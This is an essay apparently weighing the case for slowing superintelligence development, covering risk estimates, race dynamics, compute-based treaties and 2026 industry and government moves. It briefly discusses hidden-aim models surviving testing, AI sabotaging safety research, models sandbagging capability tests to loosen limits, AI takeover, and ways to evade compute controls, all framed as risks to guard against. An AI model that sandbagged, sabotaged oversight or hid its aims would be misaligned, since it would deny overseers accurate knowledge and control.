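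Failing that, the builders would need to show that the people exposed to the risk would accept it if they understood it and could count on a share of the gains. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, but only because they can't ask them, whereas AI companies and governments can ask the public. They could begin by giving representative groups in many countries the best estimates of the risks, the deaths delay would cause and the share of the benefits these groups would likely receive, and letting them question experts before they answer.

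## Would a delay make the outcome better or worse?

How much safer a delay would make people depends on what researchers, governments and rivals would do with the extra time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that researchers could use extra time much better now than a few years ago. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares learning about dangerous AI from them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

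### What would the extra time buy?

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who now works at Anthropic, starts from the 0.75% of people who die each year and a guess that dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe. He estimates that even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether someone cares mainly about humanity's survival (the lower figure) or about people alive today (the higher). Carlsmith thinks safety work could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

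There is no agreed measure of how fast alignment research advances, and the indirect evidence is not encouraging. Almost three years after the "Sleeper Agents" experiment showed that hidden aims can survive testing, METR still could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models.

AI can speed up alignment research, since much of it consists of writing code and running experiments. But AI also speeds up the research that makes models more capable. If it doubles the pace of both, safety researchers will know no more when superintelligence arrives than they would have without AI's help. A delay would slow only the capabilities research, so safety researchers could learn more before superintelligence arrives.

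*AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that researchers would also need to know that the AI helping them wasn't sabotaging their work. It might be fairly easy to become 80% confident that a model is safe, but very hard to become almost certain.

Governments need time too. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from a proposal to a law in force. A one-year delay would be too short to replace wages with a new system for providing income, but it might be enough to pass a tax on AI companies or require checks for secret loyalties in military AI, if legislators had prepared.

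### From a 75% risk to a 40% risk

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an example of how much a delay might achieve. The example covers the transition from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. It assumes that this transition would take 1.5 years at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation in the United States could cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China.

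The regulation would rely on safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system won't cause a catastrophe. Independent assessors would use them to estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would limit that risk. For three leading companies, AI Futures Project puts the limit at an average of roughly 1% a month each.

Over a year and a half, three companies at the limit would create a total risk of about 42%. If regulation stretched the transition to two and a half years, the total would rise to about 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require a limit of about 0.6%. Both limits are far looser than those in other industries. American regulators, for example, allow airliners a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

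The group chose these numbers as an illustration and says it is highly uncertain about them. The 75% is far above most forecasters' estimates, and it refers to takeover, which many people might survive. The 40% applies only if the assessors are competent and companies can't pressure them into approving dangerous work. But the case for some delay doesn't depend on the exact figures. The group thinks American regulation alone could gain a year or so. If that year cut the risk by 3.5 percentage points instead of 35, the delay would still easily meet Carlsmith's test.

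### Is it better to slow down early or late?

The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late in the transition, when the risk is higher and better AI can help with safety research. If AI doubles the speed of that research at the start of the transition and makes it ten times as fast near the end, a month gained near the end is worth five gained at the start. A fixed limit on the computing power companies use to improve their models would slow progress mostly early in the transition. Safety cases would slow companies most when the danger was greatest, and would also give them a reason to withdraw a misaligned model or choose a safer design.

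Westover (2026) argues against relying on safety cases in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the same group's blog. The post compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so assessors would have to rely on guesswork while companies pressed them to approve it. Spies could also steal a company's methods before the company's own models became dangerous. Westover adds that slowing down now would show China that the United States was serious while there was still time to negotiate.

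A month of delay is worth more later only if it happens, and a plan to stop later can fail because nobody agrees that the moment has come. Westover's objections are therefore a good reason to begin slowing down before delay is most valuable. The AI Futures Project's staff disagree about how much to slow down today, but they all support starting with a moderate slowdown immediately.

Some delays that seem long achieve very little. In late 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose letting companies use only 15% of their computing to make models more capable. They estimate that starting this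 in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

Computing power and ideas could accumulate during a pause, and developers could use them all at once when it ended. Writers on AI call this an overhang. Suppose better chips and methods double the effective computing available for the largest model every year. In four years without a pause, developers would build four models, each using twice as much effective computing as the last, and people could study each one before the next was built. After a four-year pause, a developer could jump to 16 times as much effective computing in one step.

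The jump would normally leave AI no more advanced than it would have been without the pause, so superintelligence would not arrive earlier. But people would lose the chance to learn from the models in between, and society would have to adjust much more suddenly.

The size of the overhang depends on what the pause covers. Little would build up if both AI chip production and research on better methods stopped. But governments can control chips more easily than ideas, and Carlsmith warns that as methods improve, any computing power outside anyone's control becomes more dangerous.

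Limits on how companies use their chips also leave the chips available. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share of its computing that goes to improving its models from 64% to 19%. If the limit suddenly disappeared, the company could more than triple the computing it uses for that work overnight.

Governments could avoid a jump by raising the limits in steps and checking each new generation of models. A collapsed agreement would be more dangerous, because everyone would rush at once. The AI Futures Project calls the unused computing "dry tinder". It proposes that an international deal include "mutually assured compute destruction", which would put each side's chips at risk if the deal broke down. That might remove the unused computing, but two governments preparing to destroy each other's data centres could also start a war.

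Other opponents fear that AI development might never recover from a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI depends on the momentum of investment and that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long slump in the field. The two fears are partly incompatible, since investors who had given up on AI would not have paid for an enormous stock of new chips.

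In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) sees little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about something so valuable. She compares this worry to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again.

Grace is probably right about humanity as a whole, but individuals can't wait as long. American utilities ordered no new nuclear reactors for about thirty years after 1978. A halt to AI that long might hardly matter to people born in 2200, but most people now over 60 would die before it ended.

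### Why do races make developers careless?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's level of precaution. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

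How much teams cut corners depends partly on their enmity, which is how much they mind losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they see a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capability, the leading team takes precautions equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, it takes precautions of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If it were more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

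The table gives the chance of disaster when capability varies between 0 and 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

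Knowledge raises the risk here because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close, has more reason to cut corners. Keeping teams ignorant is impractical because AI companies publish their test results, so reducing enmity is more promising. Halving enmity nearly halves the risk for two teams that know each other's capabilities, and cuts it by about a third for five teams.

The model has no option to stop, so it may make the situation look more hopeless than it is. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, an Axios article, describes companies that would be safer if everyone slowed down but fear they would lose if they slowed down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if the other holds back. Carlsmith argues that superintelligence may be different, because a side that races could destroy itself.

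Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, you have a strong reason to race too. But if the rival goes slowly, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Going slowly is then better for you as long as a world shared with the rival is worth at least 56% as much to you as one your country runs (0.5 ÷ 0.9). Two governments that both saw the choice this way could go slowly out of self-interest. Carlsmith warns that this fails if one of them doesn't believe in the danger.

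Most people live outside the United States and China. Many of them would presumably care much more about surviving than about which country won, so the two rival governments could easily accept a risk that most of humanity would refuse.

### How much time does the American lead allow?

Chinese models have almost caught up with American ones on test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3%, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

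The gap between American and Chinese models looks larger in months than in test scores. Mozilla estimates that Chinese models that anyone can download are 4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The AI Futures Project estimates a gap of 4 to 8 months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could reach 9. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Small differences in scores can represent several months of progress if the best models all score near the top of the same tests.

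These figures don't show how long the United States could safely slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that Chinese developers make some of their progress by using smuggled chips, copying American methods and training on the answers of American models. If the Americans slowed down, there would be less to copy. If Chinese progress fell to half its present speed, for example, a six-month lead would last a year. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

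Racing might not protect the American lead either. American AI companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign government, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after they built it. A slowdown that gave the companies time to improve their security could leave the United States further ahead when the lead mattered most.

The United States could therefore probably delay by about a year without China's agreement, but not by five or ten. Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether a year is enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a full stop because authoritarian states might build AI first, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland expects that making them very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. Amodei has a commercial interest in continuing, but the deeper disagreement is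 about how hard alignment is. Even in the AI Futures Project's own example, a well-used delay leaves a 40% risk of takeover, which is much lower than 75% but still terrible.

### Who would gain power from a pause?

Somebody has to decide who may build advanced AI during a pause, and whoever gets that power could keep it after the danger has passed. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a deal between the United States and China would let the two governments constantly monitor all computing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable* thought enforcing a worldwide ban would take a global government strong enough to crush any opposition.

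Governments could probably enforce a pause of a few years without creating a world dictatorship. They already restrict nuclear material and chemical weapons without one, and large data centres are hard to hide. A pause of several decades could require much more surveillance, because better methods would let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers.

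Regulators could also favour particular companies. Safety cases depend on judgement, so a government could approve a friend's model and reject a critic's on the same evidence. A limit on computing power that applied equally to every company would be harder to abuse.

Continuing at full speed also concentrates power, perhaps in the first company to build superintelligence. Some kinds of delay would counter this. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. The public would then probably get each new model before its developer could use it to build the next one. That would make it harder for a company to build a secret lead, which is one of the conditions for an AI-enabled coup.

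A voluntary pause might remove only the careful companies from the race. Suppose three companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and their systems would carry risks of 5%, 10% and 20%. The average risk is about 12%, but it rises to 15% if the safest company drops out. *We're not ready* favors a worldwide pause but leaves open whether a partial pause would be good.

Amodei believes a leading company can make its rivals safer, because recruits and customers will ask them to match its standards. That may spread inexpensive precautions, but a rival has little reason to copy one that would make it lose the race. A country can avoid this problem among its own companies by binding all the leading ones to the same rule. A company that stops racing can also keep publishing safety research for the others to use.

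### Could faster defence replace a delay?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to Andreessen's manifesto in a 2023 essay. He proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, instead of slowing everything down. Examples include cleaner indoor air and quicker vaccines against epidemics, software that is harder to break into, and tools that help people judge what is true. He called the idea "d/acc", where the "d" stands for words such as "defensive" and "decentralised".

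If society needs six more years of work to prepare for superintelligence but has only three, it could either double the pace of that work or delay superintelligence by three years. Doubling the pace requires no agreement with China or new surveillance powers. Some of the work, such as providing clean air and cheap vaccines, would save lives even if superintelligence never came.

Many technologies serve both attack and defence, however. Anthropic's model Mythos found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Such a model can help programmers repair the flaws or criminals exploit them, so the result depends on who gets it first. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations first, which sped up defence and briefly delayed access for everyone else.

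Better defences would also be much less effective against a superintelligence seeking power than against human criminals. Vaccines might deprive it of one weapon, but it could look for others. In 2025 Buterin himself accepted that defences might not be ready if superintelligence came within a few years. If weaker measures proved insufficient, he favoured being able to cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

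## Could the development of superintelligence be stopped or slowed?

Buterin's emergency cut in computing power would work only if governments knew where the world's AI chips were. Most other plans for stopping or slowing superintelligence also depend on chips, because nothing else needed for advanced AI is as hard to both make and hide.

### Why governments could control the chips

Companies train their best models on thousands of specialised chips, each costing tens of thousands of dollars. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. With the help of a few such firms, governments could count new chips as they left the factory. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so inspectors could find them from power records and satellite photographs. Better training methods would be harder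 to control than chips, because a researcher can memorise a method and take it to another country.

Chips already sold would be harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), proposes searching for them by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need constant physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant devices built into the hardware might later do some of the checking.

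### Proposals for an international agreement

The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably. The statement sets no technical limit and names nobody to enforce the ban. This vagueness probably helped it attract tens of thousands of signatures, from people as different as Meghan Markle and Steve Bannon.

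MIRI's draft treaty, published the following month, is far more specific. It limits training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use. Runs of more than 10^24 operations would be illegal, those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so training another model on that scale would be illegal. People could keep using existing models.

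The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do, 16 of them would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council that other countries could join later. Because neither trusts the other, each would use its own intelligence services to check for cheating. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions to put pressure on countries that refused to take part, and would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. The ban would last until researchers had solved the main alignment problems, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking the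 exposure of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think racing to superintelligence would be worse.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, from its scenario *AI 2040*, would slow development for years or decades without stopping it entirely. Countries would modify data centres so that their chips could run existing models but not train new ones, then allow more training as it became possible to show that this was safe. All AI research would be public, which would make cheating easier to notice and give companies less reason to develop better methods, since rivals could copy them.

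### Four ways to slow American companies

The AI Futures Project also proposes four measures that the United States could adopt alone, starting with the simplest.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, in which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. The government could order this almost immediately, but it would only be a stopgap, because companies could still prepare training data in advance and make existing models cheaper to run.

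The government could instead set minimum shares of computing for customers and for safety research, perhaps 70% and 25%. A company with 100,000 chips would then use at least 70,000 to serve customers and at least 25,000 for safety, leaving at most 5,000 for making its models more capable. It would have to publish its safety research, including nearly all the code, so if it used its safety chips to make better models, its competitors would get the results. Without this rule, auditors would have to decide which experiments were really about safety, and many experiments serve both purposes.

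Another measure would stop companies from using their newest models for AI research, for example by requiring that a model be at least nine months old. Auditors would have to examine what the models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group suggests adopting either this rule or the minimum shares, but not both.

The most ambitious measure is the ceiling on risk enforced through safety cases. The group thinks it would work best if governments could run it well. Independent assessors would have the same access as employees, and the government would average their risk estimates before applying the limit.

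| Proposal | What it restricts | Who enforces it | How cheating would be found | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, some AI research, unmonitored chips | Coalition led by the United States and China | Chip tracking, inspections, spies, whistleblowers | When researchers can build superintelligence safely |
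| Plan A | Speed of AI development | American and Chinese governments | Inspectors, modified data centres, public research | No fixed date |
| American pause | All training of leading models | American government | Checks that all computing serves customers | When longer-lasting rules are ready |
| Minimum shares of computing | Computing left for improving models | American government | Auditors, published research, whistleblowers | No fixed date; the shares change with measured AI ability |
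| Older models only | AI that companies use for AI research | American government | Auditors who examine what models are doing | No fixed date; newer models qualify as they age |
| Risk ceiling | Work that assessors judge too dangerous | American government | Assessors inside the companies | No fixed date |

The group is confident that strict limits should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. MIRI would halt progress before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research.

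### What would weaken the limits?

Better training methods would gradually weaken any limit on computing. Suppose somebody hides 1,000 H100 chips, which would cost about $30 million and fit in an ordinary warehouse. At 10^15 operations a second each, the chips could reach MIRI's upper limit in 12 days. A training run a thousand times larger would take them more than 30 years. But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, then after a little over six years the same chips could match the larger run's ability in 12 days.

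This is why MIRI's treaty also restricts some research on AI methods, which would be the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they would need interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research. A small team can test many ideas on a few machines, and much of the research that makes models more dangerous also makes them cheaper or more useful. Progress would probably slow if researchers couldn't try their ideas on a large scale, so the limits might last longer than six years. But Scher and colleagues accept that new methods could make their treaty less effective.

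Training can also look like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on many tasks and the developer trains it on its best attempts. Most of this work is running the model, just as a company does for customers. A developer could pay another firm to run the practice sessions and send back the results. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations.

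Companies might also make their models perform badly on ability tests to get the government to relax its limits. Auditors could often detect this by briefly training a model on the tested tasks. If its scores then jumped, the model probably had the ability before the training.

Spare chips covered by an agreement would add to the overhang, and spare chips outside it are also a danger. The AI Futures Project calls chips that inspectors don't know about "dark compute" and recommends keeping their number low before any treaty exists.

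### What did AI companies do in 2026?

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and more signed later. They asked the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Because they asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a pause, people who opposed an immediate slowdown could still sign.

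Amodei called for a slowdown in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed that every leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. They would need the government's help, since competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Of these steps, Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

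According to Ben Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously. Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since before the field had that name, thinks the slowdown was designed to fail.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But Karpf adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that those supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. OpenAI did delay its own sale until it could, in Altman's words, "make confident safety decisions".

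Karpf is right about penalties. METR evaluates Anthropic's work with the company's permission, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review. But a company can recommend a good rule for selfish reasons, and a law that binds Anthropic and everyone else would remedy Karpf's complaint.

Amodei outlined such a law on November 30. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators. The government could block both the release of a dangerous model and its training or use inside the company. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

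Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making models more capable.

Lifland forecasts that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though this may be slightly too low, as he acknowledges. The waiting periods look more useful. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, AI able to automate all AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement would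 delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length because research continues during it. Suppose a new model would double the speed of research, but the company must wait 90 days to use it. During the wait the company does half the work it would have done with the model, and it needs 45 days at the new speed to make up the difference. This delay recurs with each new model, whereas the company postpones the start of training only once.

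Anthropic's investors also evidently didn't expect the training delay to cost much. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after it had raised $81 billion in the largest share sale on record. Other news may have affected the price. In November METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, measured on well-specified tasks.

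A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the delay asked whether Anthropic might have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose the delay if it were a sham, and a third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. The evaluators inside the company could help settle whether the delay was real if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

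People who expect alignment to be very hard think these measures are far too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes much of the proposed law but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". A company that stays ahead can pull its rivals towards better safety, but it also pulls them towards superintelligence. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate with China, through either Plan A or MIRI's treaty. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

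### What have governments agreed to?

By December 2026 neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to limit how capable AI could become.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as self-regulation. The accord calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The accord may spread some useful habits, but it relies on promises from the companies that most need watching.

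The American government can act more forcefully when it wants to. In June it held back a model, Claude Fable 5, by using export controls to cut off global access to it. Amodei also asked Congress to pass three bills on chips. One of them, the Chip Security Act as introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. Its sponsors wanted to stop smuggling to China, but inspectors enforcing a treaty could use the same technology.

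Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. They agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and to create a channel for communicating about serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's State Council confirmed this in almost the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). But the two governments did not make clear which incidents they would report. Within days, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

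China has been keener on international institutions. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, though not a limit on AI's abilities. It has reason to distrust an American offer to count chips, because the United States already restricts which chips China can buy. Amodei wants to keep those restrictions while seeking an agreement on safety. The restrictions give the United States something to offer in a negotiation, but also give China a reason to develop a chip industry that foreign inspectors would know less about.

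An incident channel is a modest start, but it might lead to further agreements. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and within weeks agreed to ban most nuclear tests, but they did not limit the number of their long-range missiles until 1972. Both governments already understood that nuclear weapons could destroy them, but it isn't clear that either Trump or Xi thinks this about superintelligence.

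On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. These are principles rather than limits, and Britain can't slow American or Chinese companies by itself. But the G20 includes countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, whose people have had almost no say in whether anyone builds superintelligence.

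### Has anyone ever stopped a technology?

Human cloning is a counterexample to Vinge's argument that banning a powerful technology only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Dozens of countries banned human cloning after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person is probably possible, but nobody is known to have done it.

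Countries gave up very little by not cloning humans. A cloned child would give no country a military advantage, and most infertile couples have better options. The method was also unreliable, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many people found the idea repellent. Superintelligence could bring great wealth and power, so a ban would meet much stronger resistance. One person can also defy a worldwide norm, as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui did when he created the first gene-edited babies, announced in 2018. China imprisoned him for three years, which may have deterred others. Punishing violators works when each violation harms only a few people, but it would be too late if the first superintelligence killed everyone.

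Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they do bring power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today nine countries have them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000.

Nuclear restraint worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are made in large, specialised plants that inspectors can watch. Countries that gave up the bomb also got something in return, such as an ally's protection or help with nuclear power. For AI, Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to computing for permitted uses. AI chips, like uranium, are scarce and traceable, but many companies already own large numbers of them for ordinary business, whereas hardly anyone has a civilian use for weapons-grade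 uranium.

The nuclear treaty had serious failures too. India, Israel and Pakistan built bombs without ever joining it. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Some governments turned to force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. MIRI's plan to disrupt forbidden AI projects could lead to similar attacks, and a country with nuclear weapons might retaliate.

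The treaty also let the five countries that had tested bombs before 1967 keep them. A ban on superintelligence would require the leaders in AI to restrain themselves, which the nuclear powers did only in part. But nobody has superintelligence yet, so giving it up would be easier than giving up a weapon that already protects a country.

A treaty that relied on promises about AI research would probably fail in the same way as the 1972 convention on biological weapons, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, partly because it might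 expose companies' secrets. AI companies could make the same complaint about inspectors, and research on AI methods would be at least as easy to hide as a biological laboratory.

These cases show that some technologies can be stopped, but none involved a technology that was already earning companies enormous profits and whose leading developers expected much more. They give better support for slowing large training runs, which inspectors could detect, than for ending AI research everywhere. Serious efforts to control nuclear weapons began only after the weapons had destroyed two cities. Supporters of a treaty on superintelligence are asking governments to act before any comparable disaster, and MIRI believes that the first one could kill everyone.
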